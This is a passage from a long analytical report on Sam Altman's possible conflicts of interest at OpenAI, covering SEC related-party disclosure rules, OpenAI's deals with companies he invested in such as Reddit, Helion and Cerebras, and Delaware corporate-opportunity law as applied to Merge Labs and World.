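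| 6 percent of a $1 billion company, with another 5 percent held by his husband | $60 million | No, because the two stakes count together |

Even without the exception, OpenAI would have to disclose the deal only if Altman's interest was material. The 10 percent test combines Altman's holdings with those of OpenAI's other directors and executives, their families and OpenAI's largest shareholders. OpenAI would therefore lose the exception if Altman owned 4 percent of a supplier and Microsoft owned 7 percent. Separate exceptions cover contracts priced by competitive bidding and public utilities that charge rates set by law. The utility exception would cover ordinary grid power, but probably not a privately negotiated contract with a reactor company.

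Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a company must identify any reportable deal for which its own policy did not require review, or for which it did not follow the policy. This requirement would directly test the March 2024 reforms. It is much more demanding than Form 990, on which OpenAI only had to state that it enforced its policy and describe how. If Altman had stayed in the room for a vote in breach of OpenAI's rules, and the contract was reportable, the company would have to disclose the breach or risk misleading investors.

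The offering document would also show how many OpenAI shares Altman held, but his interest through the Y Combinator fund might not appear. The ownership table counts shares that a person can vote or sell, and a passive investor in a fund can usually do neither. Item 404 would cover only those of his 400 or so companies that do business with OpenAI, so a company that competed with OpenAI but did no business with it would be left out.

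The rules may change. The SEC published two sets of proposals on 19 May 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. Mondaq reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold. A higher threshold would make little difference to contracts for chips or electricity, which can run to billions of dollars. But a small contract with a young start-up could go undisclosed, even though having OpenAI as a customer may be worth far more to the start-up than the payment.

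## OpenAI's deals with companies Altman has invested in

The public had no official list of OpenAI's deals with companies that Altman partly owned until May 2026, when one came out in Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court in Oakland a document naming nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's stake in each at the end of 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the stakes totaled more than $2 billion, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy and $633 million in the payments company Stripe.

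A company's presence on the list is not evidence of a bad deal. Stripe, for example, handles payments for many internet companies, and OpenAI would probably use it whoever was chief executive. Other deals on the list are harder to dismiss, and two companies that are not on it, Rain AI and Oklo, are also relevant.

| Company | Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain AI (chips) | More than $1 million invested | Letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips, 2019 | Non-binding; never announced |
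| Reddit (discussion site) | 8.7 percent in early 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Data and advertising partnership, May 2024 | Announced |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging research) | $258 million | Joint research on stem cells, 2025 | Announced |
| Software Applications (AI software) | Passive stake through a fund | OpenAI bought the company, October 2025 | Announced |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Computing contract, January 2026 | Announced |
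| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, worth $1.7 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 | Known from testimony; a large power purchase was still only reported talks |
| Oklo (nuclear power) | Not on the court's list | None known | Possible partnership |

### Rain AI, before the reforms

In 2019, the year Altman became chief executive, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up designing processors that imitate features of the brain. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain. The letter was not binding, and Rain had no chips to deliver. OpenAI did not announce the letter, which became public when Wired reported it in December 2023. It is still unclear who negotiated it and whether the other directors approved it or knew of Altman's stake.

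The letter may never have cost OpenAI anything, but it was useful to Rain because a young chip company will find investors more easily if it can name OpenAI as a likely customer. The 2016 bylaws had a rule for contracts with a director's other businesses, but a non-binding letter may not have counted as a contract.

### Reddit

OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit on 16 May 2024, ten weeks after the board announced its reforms. The deal was the first known test of the stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI gained live access to Reddit's posts, and Reddit could build new features on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also agreed to advertise on Reddit.

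In a note at the end of the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the partnership and that its independent directors had approved it. A spokesperson added that Altman had recused himself from the decision, according to the news agency UNN. OpenAI did not give the size of his stake, but Reddit had already disclosed it in its listing documents. Robison (2024), in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, reported from those documents that he was Reddit's third-largest shareholder, with 8.7 percent. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had 3.3 percent.

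Altman gained far more from the stock market's reaction than he could have from the payments. Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 that day (Fortune, 2024), making his roughly 12 million shares worth about $690 million. The shares jumped in evening trading after the news, and NBC DFW valued his stake at about $750 million, around $60 million more. If OpenAI had overpaid Reddit by $20 million, his 8.7 percent share of the excess would have been $1.7 million.

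The directors could compare the price with what Google was paying Reddit. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI's New Deal Sees the ChatGPT Trailblazer Following a Competitor's Lead*, Google had agreed in February to license Reddit's data for a reported $60 million a year. OpenAI and Reddit did not disclose their terms. GeekWire, covering the 2026 trial, described their deal as worth $200 million but gave no duration. The annual rate would match Google's if the deal ran for a little more than three years, and would be two-thirds higher if it ran for two. Because the duration is unknown and the two companies may have bought different rights, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI paid a fair price.

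Two years later, Altman's testimony complicated the account of who had negotiated the deal. Molo suggested that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He said that other people were in the room with him and that the board kept the final say over the terms, an arrangement he called a "standard corporate recusal".

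OpenAI's 2024 statements and that testimony can both be literally true. The chief operating officer could have led the partnership while Altman joined the mediation, and Altman could have taken part in the talks but not in the decision that followed. But few readers of the 2024 announcement would have guessed that he had been involved at all.

The board's reasoning is understandable, since Altman had briefly been Reddit's interim chief executive in 2014 and later sat on its board, and he may have been the person best able to settle the dispute. The directors knew about his shares and made the final decision themselves, which is most of what Delaware law requires. But the standard practice is for a conflicted executive to answer the directors' questions and then leave. Altman, one of Reddit's largest shareholders, instead helped negotiate what OpenAI would pay Reddit before the directors voted.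 Although they could reject the terms, the directors had no way to know what a negotiator without Reddit shares would have obtained.

By the end of 2025 Altman had sold his stake, so he has no conflict over Reddit if the companies renew the deal.

### Helion

Helion, of Everett, Washington, aims to make electricity by fusing light atoms, as happens inside the sun. The technology is still commercially unproven, according to GeekWire. Altman testified that he first invested in 2015, and he became Helion's chairman the same year. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round. He later told MIT Technology Review that he had put all his "liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro Biosciences, according to Fortune (2024). He confirmed in court that he owns about a third of Helion.

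Altman brought OpenAI and Helion together. In late 2022, when he was a director of both, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never received power from Helion, and he described the agreement as giving OpenAI the chance to buy some later.

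OpenAI does not appear to have announced the 2024 agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported in June of that year, in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, that the companies were discussing a power deal. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarized a later Journal investigation in sensational terms in *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). It describes the agreement as non-binding and reports that Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, testified that fusion was too speculative for such an agreement to make sense. Zilis has children with Musk, who was suing Altman, so her opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

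OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion closely resembles its letter to Rain. In both cases OpenAI expressed interest in buying something that did not yet exist from a company its chief executive partly owned, and did not tell the public. The difference is that Altman, if his testimony is accurate, stayed out of the Helion decision, although he had asked for the partnership.

An option to buy fusion power costs OpenAI little and could become valuable, but it can be worth a good deal to Helion immediately. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which draws on the Journal's reporting, says that the agreement let OpenAI buy up to 50 gigawatts and that Helion cited this to investors. Fifty gigawatts is about a tenth of average electricity demand in the United States. In January 2025, Helion raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4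 billion. Outsiders can't tell how much of that valuation was due to OpenAI, since Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to buy power from Helion's first plant.

Altman also helped find investors for that round. The Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that he asked the Japanese investment company SoftBank to take part while it was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Those negotiations gave SoftBank an obvious reason to please OpenAI's chief executive, but OpenAI's directors would have had no contract with Helion to vote on because OpenAI was not a party to the round.

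#### The talks and the proposed investment of 2026

Altman left Helion's board on 23 March 2026. He said that OpenAI and Helion were starting to explore working together "at significant scale" and that he could no longer serve on both boards (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, 2026). He kept his shares and said he would stay out of any negotiations. He also said that leaving would make governance easier for both companies (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

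Altman's departure from Helion's board resolved his conflict of loyalty, since a director of Helion owes loyalty to Helion, and nobody can be fully loyal to both the buyer and the seller of the same electricity. His financial conflict remained, because a contract with OpenAI would raise the value of his Helion shares just as much whether or not he sat on its board.

The same day, the news site Axios, relying on one source, reported that the companies were in advanced talks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* gives the reported terms as 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035, and Business Today adds that OpenAI would initially take about 12.5 percent of Helion's output. If that share applied to 2030, Helion would have to produce 40 gigawatts that year, some 800 times the roughly 50 megawatts expected from its planned plant for Microsoft. The figures are better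 read as ambitions than as a delivery schedule.

Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement with Helion, signed in March, but did not know its details. Neither company appears to have announced a final contract since.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, according to reporting by the Journal cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation. Altman's stake would have risen on paper from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion, a gain of around $18 for every dollar OpenAI invested.

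Some employees were reportedly uneasy about the proposal and avoided a Slack channel that OpenAI had created to discuss it, because they worried that a court might see their messages. OpenAI did not make the investment, and 新智元 attributes this to strong internal opposition. Whether the directors voted on it is not public.

In June 2026 the venture firm Thrive Capital led a $465 million round that valued Helion at $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). If OpenAI had paid $500 million for shares at the $35 billion valuation, they would have been worth only about $220 million at the June price. This comparison is rough, because the OpenAI proposal may have included rights to electricity, and Helion may have had to accept a lower price once OpenAI declined. Thrive also had ties to Altman as a major investor in OpenAI. Still,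 the proposed valuation was more than twice what Helion's next investors paid, which is good evidence that the reported terms were poor for OpenAI.

Altman's stake rose in value anyway, to at least $4.1 billion according to 新智元's summary of the Journal. Helion has since attracted more money from investors with no apparent link to OpenAI. In September it added $35 million to the June round, despite the doubts about its schedule for Microsoft described in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026). In October the US government was planning to invest $175 million, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026). Other investors evidently see promise in Helion, so a partnership with it would not necessarily be a favor to Altman.

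Helion's schedule is the larger worry for OpenAI. In *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) reported that Helion had begun to hedge on when it would sell electricity. If OpenAI buys power for 2030 and Helion is late, Altman's staff will probably have to press Helion, in which he has invested, for compensation.

### Oklo, Cerebras and Retro Biosciences

Oklo, which is developing small nuclear fission reactors, has no known contract with OpenAI. Altman became its chairman in 2015, the same year he became chairman of Helion (Fortune, 2026). In May 2024 Oklo went public by merging with a shell company he had co-founded to buy a business. He stepped down as chairman in April 2025, and Oklo said this would make it easier to work with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI. Oklo is not on the court's list of companies that had done business with OpenAI by the end of 2025.

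Altman left Oklo's board before any announced deal with OpenAI, and did the same at Helion eleven months later. Because Oklo is a listed company, leaving its board also ended his duty as a director to report his holding. Anyone assessing a future contract between Oklo and OpenAI might therefore have less information about his interest than before.

Oklo's share price rose more than fivefold in the six months after Altman left, as investors bet on nuclear power for data centers, even though Oklo had no contract with OpenAI. A rise in Helion's value after a deal with OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that the deal caused it.

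Cerebras makes AI chips about the size of a dinner plate. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing power from it. The contract had grown by the time Cerebras filed to go public. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* describes a $20 billion agreement for at least 750 megawatts of computing capacity, along with a $1 billion loan to Cerebras and warrants that give OpenAI the right to buy Cerebras shares.

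This is the largest of the known deals, but Altman's interest in it is among the smallest. His $3.2 million stake was about 0.04 percent of a company then valued at roughly $8 billion, and less than 0.1 percent of his fortune as estimated by Forbes. According to 新智元, the stake grew more than sixfold within half a year, which would make it worth about $20 million. Weinberg reported in May in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the listing could eventually bring OpenAI more than $5 billion, about 300 times Altman's gain.

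The warrants correct a fault in the Rain and Helion arrangements by giving OpenAI part of the value that its order adds to the supplier, instead of leaving it all to existing shareholders such as Altman. OpenAI may still have overpaid, because the supplier may charge more for its chips to make up for the warrants. OpenAI does not appear to have said who negotiated the contract or which directors approved it.

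OpenAI's collaboration with Retro Biosciences had no price to check. Altman invested $180 million in the start-up, which aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan, and his stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI built a small AI model specialized in proteins, and the two companies used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025 they reported that the new versions raised markers of that change more than 50-fold in laboratory tests.

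OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that no money had changed hands and that Altman was not directly involved. But OpenAI contributed its researchers' time and a model built for the project, and Retro was trying to raise $1 billion that same month. A published result with OpenAI is a considerable help to a company raising money. A conflict policy that applies only to purchases above a certain amount would not cover such a project.

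OpenAI gave a fuller account when it bought Software Applications, the maker of an AI assistant for Mac computers, in October 2025. It disclosed that a fund associated with Altman held a passive stake in the company, named the two executives who had led the purchase, and said that the board's independent Transaction and Audit Committees had approved it. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI has a working procedure for such deals. Outsiders can use this disclosure and the Reddit announcement as a standard for judging other deals. No comparable account of the Helion agreements is public, although Altman's stake in Helion is by far the largest.

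### What recusal leaves out

Molo asked Altman in court what his recusal from Helion's dealings with OpenAI meant in practice. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that he said more generally that he recuses himself from related-party transactions and lets the companies' boards decide.

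By that definition, Altman could still suggest a deal, explain why OpenAI needs the product and supervise the people who work out the details. He has asked OpenAI's board to consider Helion, taken part in the Reddit talks and reportedly proposed the $500 million investment, none of which would breach a rule that covers only the decision and the final terms.

Critics of recusal point out that the remaining staff still work for the executive who recused himself. The chief operating officer who led the Reddit partnership reported to Altman. An employee who thinks a deal with Helion is foolish has to consider how saying so might affect their career, since Altman would lose money if others agreed. This pressure exists even if Altman says nothing. He also shapes OpenAI's needs more generally, since he testified that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time. If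 he persuades OpenAI that it will need tens of gigawatts of new power within a decade, staff may turn to Helion without any prompting.

Altman's deputy, Brockman, was running OpenAI's daily operations by August 2026. He has also invested in Helion, so handing him a Helion deal would not resolve the conflict of interest. The House Oversight Committee notes that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups Altman has backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

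Defenders of recusal reply that directors without a stake, rather than staff, make the final decision. Those directors can reject a deal, hire their own advisers and insist on market terms, and if they get a fair price, it hardly matters who first proposed the deal. An investor with stakes in about 400 companies will inevitably own part of many firms that OpenAI could use, and a ban on dealing with them could deprive it of good suppliers. Under such a ban, OpenAI would have had to forgo more than $5 billion in possible gains from Cerebras because Altman owned 0.04 percent of Cerebras.

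The defense of these deals depends on whether disinterested directors voted on them and whether someone can check the price. The known deals differ widely on both points.

| Deal | Altman's known part | Who approved it | Outside check on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain AI, 2019 | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Reddit, 2024 | Joined the negotiations at the board's request | Independent directors | Google's license for Reddit data |
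| Helion agreement, 2024 | Suggested working with Helion; says he was recused from the agreement | Not public | None; nobody sells fusion power yet |
| Retro Biosciences, 2025 | Not directly involved, according to OpenAI | Not public | None; no money changed hands |
| Software Applications, 2025 | Passive stake; two other executives led the purchase | Two independent board committees | Not public |
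| Cerebras, 2026 | Not public; says he is recused from all such deals | Not public | Prices of rival chip and cloud suppliers |
| Helion investment, 2026 | Reportedly proposed it | Nobody; OpenAI did not invest | June 2026 round at less than half the valuation |

For Cerebras, the reply is convincing on price, since OpenAI buys computing from several companies and can compare their offers. It is also fairly convincing for Reddit, although Altman's presence in the negotiations weakens it. It does little to defend the 2024 Helion agreement or the research with Retro. Those deals had no market price, so an independent vote would have been the main protection, and OpenAI has not said whether one took place.

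Both sides can cite OpenAI's proposed investment in Helion. Altman apparently wanted it and stood to gain billions, but OpenAI did not go ahead. That is better evidence of resistance inside the company than any policy document. But some employees with doubts would not put them in writing. If staff keep their objections out of the record, directors may see mostly the arguments in favor and approve the next proposal in good faith. It is also unclear what stopped this one. If unhappy employees or a shortage of cash stopped it, rather than the Audit Committee, the conflict procedure deserves little credit.

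OpenAI could also bar Altman from proposing deals with companies he partly owns, though nothing public indicates that it does. Such a rule would be more proportionate to his stake in Helion, which makes up a large part of his fortune, than to his $3.2 million stake in Cerebras.

The known deals are also an unrepresentative sample, because the public learns only of those that OpenAI announces, reporters uncover or a court exposes. The directors' record would look worse than it is if they had quietly turned down other proposals involving Altman's companies, and better than it is if they had quietly approved small ones.

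### Official inquiries

No court or regulator is known to have decided whether any of these deals was improper. Musk's lawsuit came closest to forcing a decision. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. After a three-week trial in May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the deals were improper, but the case left evidence on the public record, including the list of nine companies and Altman's own definition of recusal.

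The US House Oversight Committee is investigating whether companies use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of start-ups in which their executives hold stakes. On 8 May 2026 its Republican chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman asking for a briefing on the Audit Committee's work and, by 22 May, all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers since 2015. A full reply would reveal more about the March 2024 reforms than anything released so far, but none appears to be public. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and the committee would have to decide whether to continue the investigation after the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

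Comer's theory fits OpenAI imperfectly because he is concerned about donations to charity, while OpenAI's business, not its nonprofit, pays for its chips and electricity. A bad deal would therefore hurt the charity only as a shareholder. His letter relies on press reports for its account of the Helion proposal, so it does not independently confirm those reports.

Ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC on 12 May, asking it to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the company sells shares to the public. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* gives the number as six, but Reuters lists the states by name. The officials are worried about state pension funds and small investors, who would automatically own OpenAI shares through index funds. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who oversee the OpenAI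 Foundation directly, did not sign the letter.

新智元 writes that the SEC has opened an investigation, but the public record shows only that the attorneys general asked it to look into the matter. The SEC declined to comment, and because it does not usually confirm investigations, this is not evidence of whether one exists.

The agency will in any case review OpenAI's offering documents if the company goes public. That review has already begun in private, and in June The Information described a confidential draft. As 新智元 summarizes it, 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Much of that money went to Microsoft, which is both a shareholder and a supplier, so the figure does not measure what OpenAI pays companies that Altman partly owns.

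OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, which delays the public version and its account of related-party deals. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public".

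## Altman's ventures in fields OpenAI may enter

OpenAI's directors can vote on a contract to buy chips or electricity, but if Altman starts a company in a field OpenAI might want to enter, OpenAI may lose a valuable business without signing anything. Two companies he co-founded while at OpenAI raise this problem: Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces, and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity project World.

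### The corporate opportunity doctrine

Under Delaware law, a director or officer may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. This rule, the corporate opportunity doctrine, is part of the duty of loyalty. Deciding which opportunities belong to the company is difficult, but two cases provide most of the answer.

In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that an executive may not personally take a business opportunity if the company can afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or reasonable expectancy in it, and taking it would set the executive's interests against the company's. Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made candy and syrups and sold cola at its soda fountains. After Coca-Cola refused him a bigger discount, he bought the business of Pepsi-Cola's bankrupt maker for himself, had Loft's chemists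 rework the recipe, and sold the syrup to Loft. The court held that he had breached his duty and that his Pepsi shares belonged to Loft.

In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems*, Robert Broz was an outside director of a mobile phone company, CIS, and the owner of another. A broker offered Broz's company a license to operate in part of Michigan. Broz mentioned the offer informally to CIS's directors and bought the license without formally presenting it to the board. CIS sued him after a new owner bought it. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Broz in 1996 because CIS could not afford the license and was selling such licenses rather than buying them. The broker had also approached Broz as the owner of his own company, not as a director of CIS.

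Under *Broz*, a director does not have to offer every opportunity to the board first, but doing so is much safer. If directors without a stake know the facts and decline, he can go ahead. If he skips this step, a court may later decide that the company could have used the opportunity, and he may have to give up his profits even if the company lost nothing.

Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's corporation law has also let a company waive in advance its claim to particular business opportunities, or whole categories of them, in its certificate of incorporation or by a board resolution. Start-ups often do this for their investors and outside directors, who may own parts of many similar businesses. The usual clause excludes employees, so it would not cover a chief executive. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a waiver for Altman. A waiver in OpenAI Group's certificate would be on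 file in Delaware, but a board resolution could remain private.

The usual safeguards for purchases work poorly here. Recusal keeps an executive out of a decision, but if he starts a company, OpenAI may have no decision to make. Lawyers disagree about whether section 144, which protects properly approved insider deals, also covers business opportunities that an executive takes for himself. Directors would find it especially hard to notice when OpenAI had decided not to enter a business. If Altman discouraged staff from building an identity service because World already had one, the board might never learn that building one had been an option.

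### Merge Labs

Merge Labs aims to connect human brains to computers without implanting electrodes in the brain. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Altman was founding it with Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, but would have no day-to-day role. Merge was then seeking $250 million at an $850 million valuation, and expected much of the money to come from OpenAI's venture team. It announced a $252 million round in January 2026. OpenAI confirmed that it had invested and said Altman was a co-founder in a personal capacity. TechCrunch, citing a source, reported that OpenAI had made the largest single investment.

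The words "personal capacity" resemble one of the factors in *Broz*, but a court would still look at how the opportunity reached Altman. His 2017 blog post about humans merging with machines supports the view that the idea was his own. However, scientists and investors who wanted to work with him in 2025 presumably did so partly because he ran OpenAI.

OpenAI could have afforded the project. The round was about 0.6 percent of the $40 billion investment OpenAI was negotiating with SoftBank earlier that year.

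Brain interfaces were much less clearly in OpenAI's line of business, which Delaware's Court of Chancery has defined as an activity that a company has the "fundamental knowledge, practical experience and ability to pursue". OpenAI had plenty of AI expertise but no known neuroscience laboratory, and Merge's scientific founders came from elsewhere. Yet in May 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion to develop new devices for using AI. A brain interface could eventually be such a device. OpenAI gave a similar reason for investing in Merge, which is good evidence that it was interested in brain interfaces by January 2026 but weaker evidence that it was interested when Altman started Merge.

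A claimant could also describe the opportunity as a chance to invest. In 2004 the Court of Chancery let eBay's stockholders pursue a claim that executives had personally accepted cheap shares in other companies' stock market listings. The court reasoned that investing was one of eBay's lines of business because the company regularly put spare cash into securities. OpenAI also backs start-ups, but for years it did so mainly through the OpenAI Startup Fund, which it did not own or put its own money into, and that would weaken the comparison with eBay.

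The legal form of OpenAI's business adds another uncertainty. The business was still a limited liability company when the Financial Times reported on Merge, and Delaware lets such companies reduce or remove their managers' fiduciary duties by agreement. Altman's duties as a director of the nonprofit did not depend on any such agreement.

OpenAI's investment in Merge does not show that Altman first offered it the chance to start the company itself, because Merge already had founders when OpenAI bought shares. At an $850 million valuation, the new investors received between 23 and 30 percent of Merge, depending on whether the valuation included their money. The founders, staff and any earlier investors kept the rest. Altman's stake does not appear to be public, but a hypothetical 10 percent would have been worth about $85 million. If OpenAI won a claim over Merge, it could recover his shares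 or profits, but not the whole company.

OpenAI's directors could review the investment itself. Other investors, including Bain Capital, took part in the round, which is some evidence that the price was reasonable, although OpenAI's involvement may have helped persuade them. OpenAI does not appear to have said how much it invested or which directors approved the investment. It seems to have disclosed less about a company Altman co-founded than about Software Applications, in which he had only a passive stake.

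### Tools for Humanity and World

Altman founded Tools for Humanity with Blania and Max Novendstern in 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive, and he is its chairman. World, originally called Worldcoin, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and confirm that each user is a unique human. The user then receives a digital identity, World ID, stored on their phone. The project also has its own cryptocurrency.

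World has grown far more slowly than planned. According to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report, Orbs had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2 percent of the company's goal of a billion. Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, began cutting jobs in June.

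OpenAI would have had a weak claim to this business in 2019, when it was mainly a research laboratory with no known plans for iris scanners or a cryptocurrency. Any such claim would probably be too late now, because Delaware courts generally apply a three-year time limit. For a claim to Merge, that period would end in about 2028.

The two companies' interests have moved closer together since then, and OpenAI could become World's customer or its competitor. In July 2026 the World Foundation, which oversees the network, raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organizations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). OpenAI sells AI agents, and businesses that deal with agents will often want to know whether a real person is behind them. OpenAI could offer its own way to verify this to the hundreds of millions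 of people who use ChatGPT. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that OpenAI was exploring letting people sign in to other companies' apps with their ChatGPT accounts. In January 2026 Forbes reported that OpenAI was working on a social network and had considered using either the Orb or Apple's Face ID to keep out bots.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a major partnership with World. It sends ChatGPT users who need to prove their age to Persona, an unrelated identity company. This is modest evidence that Altman's interest in World does not decide OpenAI's choice of partners, though World's Orb would be inconvenient for age checks because users have to visit one in person.

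| | Pepsi (*Guth*) | Michigan license (*Broz*) | Merge Labs | Tools for Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company afford it? | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| In its line of business? | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Not in 2019; closer now |
| Did it have an interest or expectancy? | Yes | No | Arguable | None known in 2019 |
| Did the executive use its resources? | Yes | No | None known before OpenAI invested | None known |
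| Did he offer it to the board? | No | Only informally | Not public | Not public |
| Result | Guth lost | Broz won | No known claim | No known claim |

Courts judge a corporate opportunity as it stood when the executive took it, so the doctrine does little when a company later moves into its chief executive's other business. OpenAI has faced similar problems with outside directors. It announced in 2018 that Musk would leave its board to avoid a future conflict as his company Tesla did more work on AI. Reid Hoffman left in 2023 because of possible conflicts with his investments in AI companies. Neither departure depended on a particular deal. For Altman, the equivalent step would be to leave the board of Tools for Humanity, as he left Helion's and Oklo's, although he would presumably keep his shares.

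World also gives Altman an unusual financial interest in how AI affects the internet. World ID will become more useful as it gets harder to tell people from machines, and OpenAI's products contribute to that problem. Investors have valued Tools for Humanity at about $3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed privately for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. But Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, so World's success could affect his fortune more than OpenAI's would. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced any OpenAI product.

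### Proposed chip and rocket ventures

A chip company that Altman proposed in 2023 would have met the *Guth* test more easily than either Merge or Tools for Humanity. Bloomberg reported that, before his dismissal that November, he sought tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern investors for a business that would compete with Nvidia. OpenAI depended on AI chips and later designed its own with the chipmaker Broadcom. The venture did not go ahead in that form, and it was never clear whether OpenAI would have owned it.

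In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had held talks with the rocket start-up Stoke Space. Under one proposal, OpenAI would have invested billions of dollars over time and taken control of Stoke. The talks ended without a deal. Under that proposal, Altman would not have been taking an opportunity from OpenAI, since the rockets would have belonged to it, but the directors would have had to decide whether OpenAI needed a rocket company.

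### Time, attention and outside roles

Even a venture in an unrelated field takes some of a chief executive's time. OpenAI does not appear to have published any limit on how many boards Altman may join, how many companies he may found or how much time he may spend on them. Its 2024 tax return describes a process for disclosing conflicts, which does not itself restrict outside work. His employment contract may set limits, but it is not public. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would normally have to file its top executives' contracts, which could show whether his does.

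Many large American companies limit their chief executive to one or two outside boards. Such a limit might not have stopped Altman from co-founding Merge, particularly if he did not become a director. A rule requiring approval from OpenAI's board before he starts or helps run another company would be more useful, because it would also let the directors consider whether OpenAI wanted the business for itself.

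Altman's previous employer, Y Combinator, faced the same question. Its co-founder Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that it had not dismissed Altman but had told him in 2019 to choose between running Y Combinator and working full-time at OpenAI. However, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman lost his job because some partners distrusted him, and that they had complained that he used his position to get priority in investments. The reported complaint resembles a corporate opportunity claim.

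The amount of time Altman now spends on his outside companies is not public. Blania runs Tools for Humanity, and most of Altman's 400 or so investments probably need little from him. He has given up two chairmanships since April 2025, and Brockman handles much of OpenAI's daily business. This suggests that Altman's outside roles take less time than their number implies. But Brockman's role also means OpenAI could operate normally for some time with a distracted chief executive, so the effect would be hard for outsiders to notice.

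### The defense of these ventures

Altman's ventures may help OpenAI's mission even if OpenAI doesn't own them. If AI makes it difficult to tell who is human online, a reliable test could benefit many people. The nonprofit's directors could reasonably prefer that an independent company run it, especially since many people would not want the maker of ChatGPT to hold their biometric data. The nonprofit also has no stockholders who lose money when someone else takes a profitable idea. This argument has been weaker since the recapitalization, because OpenAI Group has stockholders, including the Foundation, which could spend its share of any profits on charitable work.

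Altman's defenders can also point out that none of this was secret. His role in World has been public for years, and newspapers reported on Merge five months before OpenAI announced its investment. Anyone who has bought OpenAI shares recently could have known that he had other companies. This publicity is a good defense against a charge of deception, but it does not show that the directors consented. To decide whether OpenAI wanted a business for itself, they would have needed to know the business's plans and Altman's stake in it before he committed himself, and a newspaper article is a poor substitute for that information.

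Chang (2026) writes in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's private filing for a listing makes closer scrutiny of Altman's investments possible. Under the disclosure rules, OpenAI will probably have to reveal more about Merge, because it bought shares in the company, than about Tools for Humanity, with which it has no known contract.

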